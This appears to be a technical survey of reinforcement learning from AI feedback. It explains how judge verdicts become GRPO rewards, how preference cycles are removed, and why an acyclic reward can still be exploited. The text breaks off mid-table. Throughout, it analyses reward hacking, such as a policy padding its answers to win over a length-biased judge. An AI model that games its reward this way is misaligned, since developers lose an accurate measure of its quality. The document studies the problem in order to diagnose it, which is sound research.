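# Reward hacking and over-optimisation under reward signals without preference cycles

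## How a judge's comparisons become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another language model, the judge, in place of human raters. The model in training answers a prompt several times, the judge evaluates the answers, a program turns the verdicts into numbers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people do the judging, and much of its appeal is that it is cheaper. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a leading model less than a cent. On some tasks the cheaper labels work about as well. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained summarisers with each kind of feedback and compared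 them with a baseline trained with neither. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback model 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Judges often compare two answers at a time, and may place answer A above B, B above C, and C above A. Such a loop is a preference cycle, and no ranking of the three answers agrees with all three verdicts. Recent methods delete enough verdicts to break every cycle before training. This leaves an acyclic reward, one whose comparisons all agree with a single ranking. A model can still exploit the judge's mistakes to get high scores without improving its answers, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time produces a consistent ranking with no cycle in it. Limiting how far training moves the model, combining several judges, or changing how a judge reaches its verdict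 can help to varying degrees.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Many of the systems relevant here update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. In each round, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a group of answers to each (64 per question in the original experiments). A judge or a reward model then scores every answer. The program compares each score with the others in its group and adjusts the policy's parameters accordingly. The next round uses new prompts and the adjusted policy.

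The current policy generates the answers in each round, so the judge compares different answers late in training than it did at the start. Its accuracy on the early answers does not guarantee accuracy on the later ones.

### Scores, comparisons and learned rewards

The simplest verdict is a pointwise score, a grade for one answer on its own. Lee and colleagues asked a judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a score of 7.4. These scores cannot form a cycle because numbers have an order.

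In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this as the standard format in RLAIF and say it catches finer differences than pointwise scores do. A known weakness is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

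Comparing every pair also takes many calls to the judge, because a group of $G$ answers contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, which is six pairs for four answers and 120 for sixteen. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges sixteen answers in a ring and compares only neighbours, which takes sixteen calls. Each answer appears once first and once second, so position bias cancels.

A third option is to train a separate reward model on a stock of comparisons and let it do the scoring. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and ties the scores to the chance of winning a comparison:

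$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The penalty for each verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that verdict. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B.

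A Bradley–Terry reward model assigns one number to each answer, so its ranking has no cycles even when the training data do. If the data contain one verdict for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, the best-fitting scores for the three answers are equal. Learned rewards of this kind were therefore acyclic long before researchers tried to remove cycles.

Reward models have a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. They learn from answers written by the initial policy, but the policy's answers become less like these as training continues. Having the judge score answers directly removes the need for a reward model. On a summarisation task with a small judge, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the one trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons.

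### Preferences as a graph

A set of pairwise verdicts can be drawn as a directed graph. Each answer is a point, each win is an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie has no arrow. A preference cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. The shortest cycle has three answers, because any two answers have at most one arrow between them.

Liu and colleagues gave several judges four candidate answers per prompt from RewardBench2, a test set for reward models, and measured the share of prompts where a judge's verdicts contained at least one cycle. It was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures apply only to groups of four. Larger groups offer many more chances for a cycle, since four answers contain four possible triples and sixteen contain 560.

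The graph also yields a reward without a reward model, by subtracting each answer's losses from its wins. Suppose a judge compares every pair among four answers, and its verdicts all fit the ranking A, B, C, D. The scores are then 3, 1, −1 and −3. If one verdict is reversed so that C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Each of them has two wins and one loss, so the scores become 1, 1, 1 and −3. The reward still ranks D last but no longer separates the other three.

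### From scores to an update

GRPO does not use these scores as they are. It uses the group-relative advantage, which is an answer's score minus the mean of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The scores 3, 1, −1 and −3 have a mean of 0. Their squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. (This divides by the number of answers, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does in its formula.) The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For the group with the cycle, the same calculation gives 0.58 each for A, B and C, and −1.73 for D. The policy learns to avoid D but gets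 no guidance about which of the other three is best.

When the judge gives one verdict on a whole answer, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in that answer. If an answer wins because its conclusion is right, training therefore reinforces its padding along with its conclusion.

### Random and systematic errors

The proxy reward is the number that training raises. The target quality is what the developers want that number to measure, such as correctness or what informed people would prefer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two the proxy gap, and note that in RLAIF the reward inherits the judge's blind spots.

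A judge's random errors, or noise, vary from one comparison to the next without a pattern, so the judge might get the same pair right on a second attempt. Its systematic errors, or bias, recur for certain kinds of answers or questions. Repeating a comparison and averaging the results reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. If that is right, cycle removal, which Liu and colleagues designed to filter out random errors, addresses the smaller share of an AI judge's errors.

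A preference for long answers is the standard example of a systematic error. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is better. A judge that scored 85% on the first kind of pair and 60% on the second would have a length bias of 25 percentage points.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the policy writes four answers. The shortest is correct. The longest includes details about altitude and shell colour but gives the wrong time. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives six consistent verdicts, which produce scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 from longest to shortest. The wrong answer receives an advantage of 1.34 and the correct one −1.34. A program that searches the graph of these verdicts for cycles finds none and leaves the reward unchanged.

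Position bias is also systematic, but it is easier to deal with because the people running the training choose the order of the answers and can reverse it. The policy, however, determines the length of its answers, so training can change the length to raise the score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model optimised against a biased judge may learn to exploit the bias without improving its answers.

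### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of improving target quality. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition also needs a threshold for the true reward, because a policy can fall short of the best possible result without reward hacking.

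Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy reward stops improving target quality or starts to lower it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. Each smaller model gave every answer a single number, so none contained a preference cycle.

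Many papers, including *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" interchangeably. The terms are worth distinguishing because reward hacking concerns where a gain in reward comes from, while over-optimisation concerns a stretch of the training run. In a hypothetical run, the judge's average score climbs from 5 to 7 to 8 while the share of correct answers goes from 60% to 70% to 65%. In the first stretch, the policy may be learning both to reason better and to pad its answers. The padding would be reward hacking even though correctness is still rising. Over-optimisation begins only in the second stretch, where the score rises and correctness falls.

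Reward hacking and over-optimisation both differ from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that has learned to score well with a length-biased judge will usually score well on new prompts too. In Lambert's account, the model has become better at a proxy that was never quite the right measure.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

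Researchers usually plot over-optimisation against the policy's distance from a reference policy, which is an earlier version of the same model, often the one training started from. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference.

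$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose the egg question has only two possible answers, a long one and a short one. The reference policy gives each half the time, and the trained policy gives the long one 90% of the time. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. It would also be 0.37 if the trained policy gave the short, correct answer 90% of the time, because the divergence measures only how much the policy changed, whether or not its answers improved.

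Training can discourage this distance with a KL penalty, which grows with the divergence. *DeepSeekMath* included one in GRPO with a weight of 0.04. The penalty is optional, and according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations set its weight to zero.

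## How preference cycles are removed before training

Liu and colleagues published two versions of their method for removing preference cycles. *Taming the Judge* (October 2025) called the method Deconflicted Graph Rewards and treated cycles as logical conflicts in the judge's feedback. The revision, *Voting with the Graph*, renamed it Topological Consensus Rewards and treats cycles as a symptom of random error. In both versions, a program deletes a few of the judge's verdicts so that no cycle remains, then computes the reward from the rest.

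### The procedure

The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. The program draws the verdicts as a graph of arrows from winners to losers. (Some other methods merge the verdicts of several judges into one graph at this point.)

The program then looks for the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, called a minimum feedback arc set. After deleting these arrows, it scores each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. GRPO or a similar algorithm standardises the scores within the group to get group-relative advantages, which it uses to update the policy.

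If a group's verdicts contain no cycle, the program deletes nothing and the reward is the usual number of wins minus losses.

### An example with one cycle

Suppose the policy writes five answers whose true order of quality is A, B, C, D, E. The judge gets nine of the ten comparisons right but picks C over A, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is the only cycle, because D loses to A, B and C, and E loses to the other four.

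Deleting any one of the three verdicts breaks the cycle, so the smallest possible deletion has three solutions. They lead to different scores:

| Answer | All ten verdicts | Without "C beats A" | Without "A beats B" | Without "B beats C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| E | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

With all ten verdicts, the group-relative advantages are 0.79 for each of A, B and C, −0.79 for D and −1.58 for E. If the program deletes the mistaken verdict, they become 1.15, 0.77, 0.38, −0.77 and −1.53, which pushes the policy most strongly towards A, the best answer. If it deletes "B beats C" instead, C gets the advantage of 1.15, although it is the third-best answer. Nothing in the graph favours one deletion over another. Choosing among the three at random would give A, B and C two points each on average, the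 same as before. For a lone cycle of three answers, the method therefore replaces a tie with a ranking that may or may not be right.

The graph is more informative when the judge misjudges answers that are further apart. Suppose the judge's only mistake is to pick D over A. This creates three cycles: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. Deleting the verdict "D beats A" breaks all three, and no other single deletion does. The scores are then 3, 2, 0, −1 and −4, which rank the answers correctly. The correct verdicts about B and C count as evidence against the mistaken one, which Liu and colleagues call "topological majority voting".

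### Finding the smallest deletion

The simplest way to find a minimum feedback arc set is exhaustive search. The program lines up the answers in every possible order, counts the arrows that point backwards in each, and keeps the order with the fewest. Deleting that order's backward arrows leaves only forward ones, which cannot form a cycle. The search is quick for five answers, which have 120 possible orders, but sixteen answers have about 21 trillion. Faster exact methods exist, but the general problem is NP-hard even when every pair has a winner, as Braverman and Mossel (2007) note in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, so no known exact method is fast on every large group.

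Liu and colleagues' revision therefore approximates the solution with a greedy heuristic that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. The heuristic builds a single order from both ends, removing each answer from the graph once it is placed. It puts any answer with no remaining wins at the back and any answer with no remaining losses at the front. When neither kind is left, it puts the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses at the front. The result never contains a cycle, although the heuristic sometimes deletes more verdicts than necessary.

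In the first example, the heuristic moves E and then D to the back. That leaves A, B and C with one win and one loss each, so the heuristic needs a tie-breaking rule. If that rule picks the answer listed first, the program's arbitrary listing order determines which of the three gets the highest reward.

### Win rates, Elo and HodgeRank

Other methods turn the same verdicts into scores without deleting any. The simplest uses the win rate, which is the share of an answer's comparisons that it wins. When there are no ties, win rates and wins minus losses give the same advantages after standardisation.

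Elo ratings come from chess. Every answer starts at 1500 points. Each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner, and it moves more points when the result is a surprise. Liu and colleagues' version goes through the verdicts repeatedly until the ratings settle or it has made 100 passes.

HodgeRank, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced, looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to the verdicts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ beat answer $j$, −1 if it lost and 0 for a tie. HodgeRank chooses the scores $s_i$ that minimise

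$$\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2$$

subject to the scores adding up to zero. Setting the derivative for $s_i$ to zero gives $\sum_j (s_i - s_j) = \sum_j Y_{ij}$. If the judge has compared every pair among $n$ answers, the left side equals $n s_i$, so each score is simply the answer's wins minus its losses, divided by $n$. In the first example the scores are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. Standardisation removes the division by $n$, and the advantages are the same as for plain wins minus losses.

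According to the theory behind HodgeRank, any set of pairwise verdicts splits into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that contributes nothing to the scores. A cycle gives each of its members one win and one loss, which cancel, so counting wins and losses treats the members as tied on those comparisons even if the cycle is left in. Deleting a verdict improves on this only if the program tends to delete verdicts that are wrong.

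### How often judges produce cycles

*Taming the Judge* introduced the Conflict Detection Rate, which the revision renamed the Cycle Incidence Rate. It is the share of groups whose verdicts contain at least one cycle, and computing it requires no human labels. The rate was about 5–9% across the judges that Liu and colleagues tested on groups of four.

Rates elsewhere vary with the judge and the task. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles among three answers at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Larger groups are also much more likely to contain a cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of all triples formed a cycle, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. The cycles were concentrated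 in some of the documents. Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in 30.4% of triples on its worst document, more than the 25% expected from coin flips, but few or none on the median document.

### The noise model

To justify deleting verdicts, Liu and colleagues assume that the answers have a true ranking (which rules out truly cyclic preferences), that the judge's errors are independent, and that the judge is right more than half the time.

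Braverman and Mossel had studied the same model for problems such as ranking football teams from one match per pair. Suppose each verdict is right with probability 0.8. An ordering that contradicts one more verdict than another is a quarter as likely to be the true one, because a factor of 0.8 in its probability becomes 0.2. The ordering that contradicts the fewest verdicts is therefore the most likely. Braverman and Mossel also proved that in large groups this ordering is very probably close to the true one, although neighbours in the ranking remain hard to separate because they are compared directly only once, and that verdict may be wrong.

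Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation, where they knew which verdicts were errors. Errors made up 85.2% of the verdicts their method removed, against a baseline of 20.1%. The success rate depends on group size and the kind of noise. If a judge errs independently on a fifth of all comparisons in groups of four, working through all 64 possible sets of verdicts shows that 43% of groups would contain a cycle, and that the smallest deletion would remove an error in only about 53% of those. Many of these groups contain a single cycle of three answers, where the choice of which verdict to delete is arbitrary.

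Gupta and Kumar tested the deletions on real judges. They computed exact minimum feedback arc sets and measured how well the resulting ranking of the eight summarisation systems matched the ranking from human ratings. On coherence, the match was better than with plain win rates for one judge, worse for another and the same for the other two. Each difference came from one pair of systems out of 28 changing places. The test is small and concerns overall rankings, not training rewards, but it gives no sign that deletion brings a judge closer to human opinion.

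The model assumes that the judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, which is a stronger assumption than being right on most pairs. A judge with an 80% chance of being right on each comparison satisfies it. Another judge could have the same overall accuracy but be wrong whenever the worse answer is longer, if such pairs make up a fifth of the total and it is right on all the others. The model does not cover this second judge. Braverman and Mossel remark that their proofs still hold with some dependence between errors, provided that the chance of a correct verdict stays above one half for each pair whatever the other verdicts were, but the length bias violates that condition too.

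Other evidence counts against the idea that cycles are mostly random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four sets: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. They repeated every comparison with four wordings and in both orders. If choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise, and A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, then A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The models broke rules of this kind more often than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the choices better.

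The rule is stricter than Liu and colleagues' noise model, which requires only that the better answer win more than half the time, so only some violations of the rule would conflict with that model. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. More samples would not remove such a cycle. If a judge of answers also switches between rankings, such as one that rewards brevity and one that rewards detail, the verdict that the program deletes may be part of a coherent view rather than a mistake. Chawla and colleagues did not test judges on a policy's answers, so it is uncertain how far their finding applies to training.

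### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's language models, Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related algorithm that works with the probability of a whole answer instead of individual tokens. Their main benchmark was Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares the policy's answers to difficult requests with those of a fixed baseline model. Higher scores mean more wins. The overall scores in *Taming the Judge* were:

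| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Pointwise scores | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Ranking the whole group at once | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Win rates | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Elo | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Cycle removal | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from using pairwise comparisons at all. Training with cycle removal scored 1.3 points higher than training with win rates for the larger model and 0.5 points higher for the smaller one. On WritingBench, a writing test scored out of ten by a language model, cycle removal did slightly better than win rates for the larger model (8.416 against 8.402) and slightly worse for the smaller one (8.322 against 8.373). In the mathematics part of Arena-Hard, the smaller model scored 46.0 both before training and after training with cycle removal, and 48.0 after training with Elo.

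The revision gives spreads and adds a comparison with HodgeRank. On Arena-Hard, cycle removal scored 52.9 ± 1.1, HodgeRank 52.5 ± 1.0 and plain win rates 51.6 ± 1.0. Cycle removal's 1.3-point lead over win rates is only slightly larger than the spread of either score, and its 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank is well within the spread.

The HodgeRank result also raises doubts about the method. HodgeRank and win rates produce the same advantages when the judge compares every pair and declares no ties, yet their scores differ by 0.9 points. Either the treatment of ties made a large difference, or two runs with the same reward can differ by that much. Neither explanation involves removing cycles, and the gap is about 70% as large as the 1.3-point lead that cycle removal has over win rates.

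The deletions also seem unlikely to have a large effect. If the training groups contained cycles about as often as the test groups of four, cycle removal and wins minus losses gave the policy the same advantages in more than 90% of groups.

The best evidence for cycle removal is that its gains are consistent. In *Taming the Judge*, it raised win rates on Arena-Hard with each of three judges, by 1.3 points on average, and the largest gain (2.27 points) came with a weaker judge, Qwen3-14B. It was also ahead at every group size from four to seven. These comparisons overlap, so they are not independent trials, but a method with no effect would probably have lost some of them.

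Liu and colleagues also tried cruder ways of breaking cycles. Deleting a random verdict from each cycle gave a score of 51.6, and reversing one gave 51.0, compared with 51.2 for leaving the cycles alone and 52.7 for the smallest deletion. With a spread of about one point, the differences among the three lower scores mean little. Reversal is riskier than deletion. In the five-answer example, reversing "C beats A" would restore the true ranking, but reversing "A beats B" would cut A's score to 0 and put it behind both B and C.

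### The prompt with the fewest cycles

A judge's cycle rate depends partly on its instructions. Liu and colleagues compared four judging prompts, measuring accuracy on RewardBench2 as the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the correct answer over an incorrect one. They then trained a policy with each prompt. In their numbering, the results were:

| Prompt | Groups with a cycle | Accuracy | Arena-Hard, win rates | Arena-Hard, cycle removal |
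|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 | 52.7 |

The prompt with the fewest cycles was the least accurate. Across the four prompts, the correlation between cycle rate and accuracy was 0.98, so the more accurate judges were less consistent. Four prompts are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that a low cycle rate does not guarantee a good judge.

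Liu and colleagues explain the pattern through ties. P3 and P4 list the same criteria in almost the same words. The main difference is that P3 instructs the judge to find a clear winner whenever possible, while P4 instructs it to choose one only with "absolute confidence" and otherwise declare a tie. A tie adds no arrow to the graph, so a judge that declares more ties has fewer chances to produce a cycle. The accuracy measure also counts a tie as a failure, so part of P4's lower accuracy comes from ties rather than wrong choices. A judge that called every pair a tie would have a cycle rate of zero but would provide no signal for training the policy.

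These figures also allow a rough check of the noise model. With P5, which asks for clear winners, the judge failed to pick the correct answer in 15.8% of comparisons. If those failures were independent errors, equally likely for every pair, about 36% of groups of four would contain a cycle. The measured rate was 6.3%, which an independent error rate of about 2% would produce. Ties account for some of the gap. The judge's mistakes would account for more if they fell mostly on answers next to each other in quality, because a single mistake of this kind creates no cycle. But these two explanations probably don't account for the whole gap. Many of the judge's mistakes are probably consistent with its other verdicts, and a program that searches for cycles cannot find them.

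### Checkpoints and evaluators

*Taming the Judge* reports the highest benchmark score that each method reached during training. The revision instead selects a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, by its performance on validation data. This is better practice because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. But both procedures can hide over-optimisation. Suppose a policy's Arena-Hard score rises to 52 and then falls to 47 while the judge's reward keeps increasing. The first procedure would report 52, and the second would probably report a score close to that.

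Another weakness is that language models score the answers on all of the benchmarks, including MT-Bench, the third one Liu and colleagues used. If the judge in training and the evaluator afterwards both favour long or confident answers, a policy that learns to write such answers will score higher with both without becoming more useful. Human raters, or questions with checkable answers, would help to distinguish higher scores from greater usefulness.

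Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimisation because they tracked both the proxy reward and a separate gold score during training. Liu and colleagues' appendices include the judging prompts, pseudocode for each method, and tests with different judges and group sizes, but do not plot the judge's reward against an independent measure of quality. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether a policy trained on the acyclic reward eventually gets worse while its reward keeps rising.

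## Why a reward without cycles can still be exploited

Whether a policy could exploit an acyclic reward depends largely on what the terms mean, and benchmark scores cannot settle it. A reward is acyclic if the comparisons within its ranking are consistent with each other. Exploitability depends on how the proxy's ranking relates to the target's, and it arises wherever the two rank a pair of answers in opposite orders.

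Removing cycles from a judge's verdicts guarantees that they fit some ordering of the answers, but not necessarily the true one. Four answers form six pairs, so without ties a judge can return 64 different sets of verdicts. Only 24 of these contain no cycle, one for each way of ordering the answers. If the answers have a true order, one of the 24 matches it and the other 23 get at least one pair wrong, including one that reverses the true order completely.

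### What a single score can represent

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025; not the Liu and colleagues who devised cycle removal) define a reward as capturing a set of preferences if, whenever more than half of people prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. They proved that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. Without ties, that is the same as requiring the preferences to be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

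Scores cannot represent a preference cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the scores would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. When every pair has a winner and there is no cycle, each answer's number of wins can serve as its score. If A beats B, then A also beats every answer that B beats, because otherwise there would be a cycle. A therefore has more wins than B.

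Every reward that gives each answer a single number is therefore acyclic, including but not limited to Bradley–Terry reward models. The theorem places no other condition on the scores. For example, word count is a scalar reward, and it ranks answers transitively.

A biased judge can also pass a stricter test than the absence of cycles. The Bradley–Terry model specifies the strength of each preference as well as its direction, and it fits exactly only if the log odds of the comparisons add up to zero around every loop. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of human comparisons, points out that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers passes this test. It passes because such a preference is itself a score. Suppose a judge gives an answer 1 point for being correct and 0.5 for every extra hundred words. Each answer still has a single total, so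 the log odds cancel around any loop. But a wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one scores half a point more and wins 62% of the time.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and quality falls with length. The judge correctly prefers the 100-word answer to the 400-word answer, but it wrongly prefers the longer answer in every other pair.

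The judge's verdicts contain three cycles, and its only correct verdict is part of all three. No other verdict is, so the only way to break every cycle by deleting a single verdict is to delete the correct one.

| Answer | True place | Wins minus losses | Advantage | After deletion | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 4th | +1 | 1.00 | +2 | 1.26 |
| 300 words | 3rd | +1 | 1.00 | +1 | 0.63 |
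| 200 words | 2nd | −1 | −1.00 | −1 | −0.63 |
| 100 words | 1st | −1 | −1.00 | −2 | −1.26 |

Before the deletion, the reward already favoured the two longer answers, but it could not distinguish the worst answer from the second worst. After the deletion, it ranks the four answers in exactly the reverse of their true order. Its correlation with the true order falls from −0.89 to −0.99, and the push towards the longest answer grows by about a quarter.

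If the verdicts are the same but the longest answer is truly the best, the judge is right on five of the six pairs, the deletion removes its only mistake, and the resulting ranking is perfect. The graph, the deletion and the advantages are identical in both cases, so a program given only the verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases.

With a judge that always prefers the longer answer, as in the egg example, there is not even a cycle to delete.

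### When removing cycles helps

Cycle removal is meant for the version of the example with five correct verdicts, and the case for it is sound there. *Voting with the Graph* calculates the expected number of three-answer cycles that a verdict joins. Let $p$ be the probability that a verdict reflects the judge's consistent signal, and take an erroneous verdict between two answers that are $d$ places apart in the ranking. Each of the $d-1$ answers between them completes a cycle if its verdicts against those two answers are both free of error, so the erroneous verdict joins about $(d-1)p^2$ cycles. An error-free verdict can join a cycle only if another verdict in that cycle is wrong, so among $n$ answers it joins at most $(n-2)p(1-p)$. With eight answers and $p=0.8$, an error that puts the worst answer above the best joins 3.84 cycles on average, against at most 0.96 for an error-free verdict.

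In the simulations behind the 85.2% success rate, deletion was more accurate in larger groups. 76.3% of deleted verdicts were errors in groups of eight answers, compared with 91.6% in groups of twelve. The same researchers compared training runs on smaller groups, of four to seven answers.

Fewer random errors also mean fewer contradictory updates. If noise puts the same kind of answer first in one group and last in the next, training raises its probability and then lowers it. An algorithm that trained directly on the pairs in a cycle would have to raise A relative to B, B relative to C, and C relative to A. Counting wins and losses avoids this contradiction because it treats the three as tied.

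Liu and colleagues distinguish $p$, the share of verdicts free from random fluctuation, from accuracy, which systematic bias also reduces. A judge that consistently favours longer responses can therefore have a $p$ close to 1 and still be wrong most of the time. In their terms, the correct verdict in the constructed example is the random error and "longer is better" is the signal. Removing that error brings the reward closer to the verdicts the judge would give without random fluctuation. This improves the reward when those verdicts are mostly right and makes it worse when they are mostly wrong.

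Most judges are right far more often than once in six, so the example is extreme. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined whether consistency implies accuracy in 21 judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured one position in the prompt. Over pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but these two were off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Part of their reliability comes from running at temperature 0, which is an easy way to make a judge consistent because it suppresses random variation.

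In the same study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which is evidence against treating length as the typical bias of current judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed, harmless string of padding to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the padding test is closer to what matters in training because a policy can write padded answers that no existing benchmark contains.

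Length is only a convenient example. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish a judge's invariance (its steadiness when only irrelevant features change) from its sensitivity to changes in what it is supposed to measure, and prove that neither determines the other. Among judges with an invariance of at least 0.90, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319.

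Removing cycles from a ranking also doesn't make up for a poor judge. In Gupta and Kumar's summarisation test, one judge's ranking of eight systems agreed with the human ranking on 15 pairs and disagreed on 13. All five ways of computing the ranking, including exact cycle removal, gave the same result. A more accurate procedure sometimes even produces more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges were more accurate, but also more often intransitive, when they reasoned step by step before a pairwise verdict. The opposite can hold across models, since the same paper found GPT-4o less intransitive than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

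### The formal definition of hackability

Skalse and colleagues turned the relation between proxy and target into a definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average return that a policy $\pi$ earns under one reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

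Some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. There are two uninteresting exceptions. In the first, one of the rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy can raise or lower it. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

The main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities), two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. This applies to the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities. It also applies to the set of policies whose reward is within a fixed margin of the best, so ruling out poor policies does not help. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

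The condition is so demanding because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail it. Suppose, in another constructed case, that answers A, B and C are truly worth 10, 9 and 0, while the proxy scores them 2, 0 and −2. A cautious policy always writes B. An ambitious one attempts A but ends up with C four times in ten:

| Policy | Target | Proxy |
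|---|---|---|
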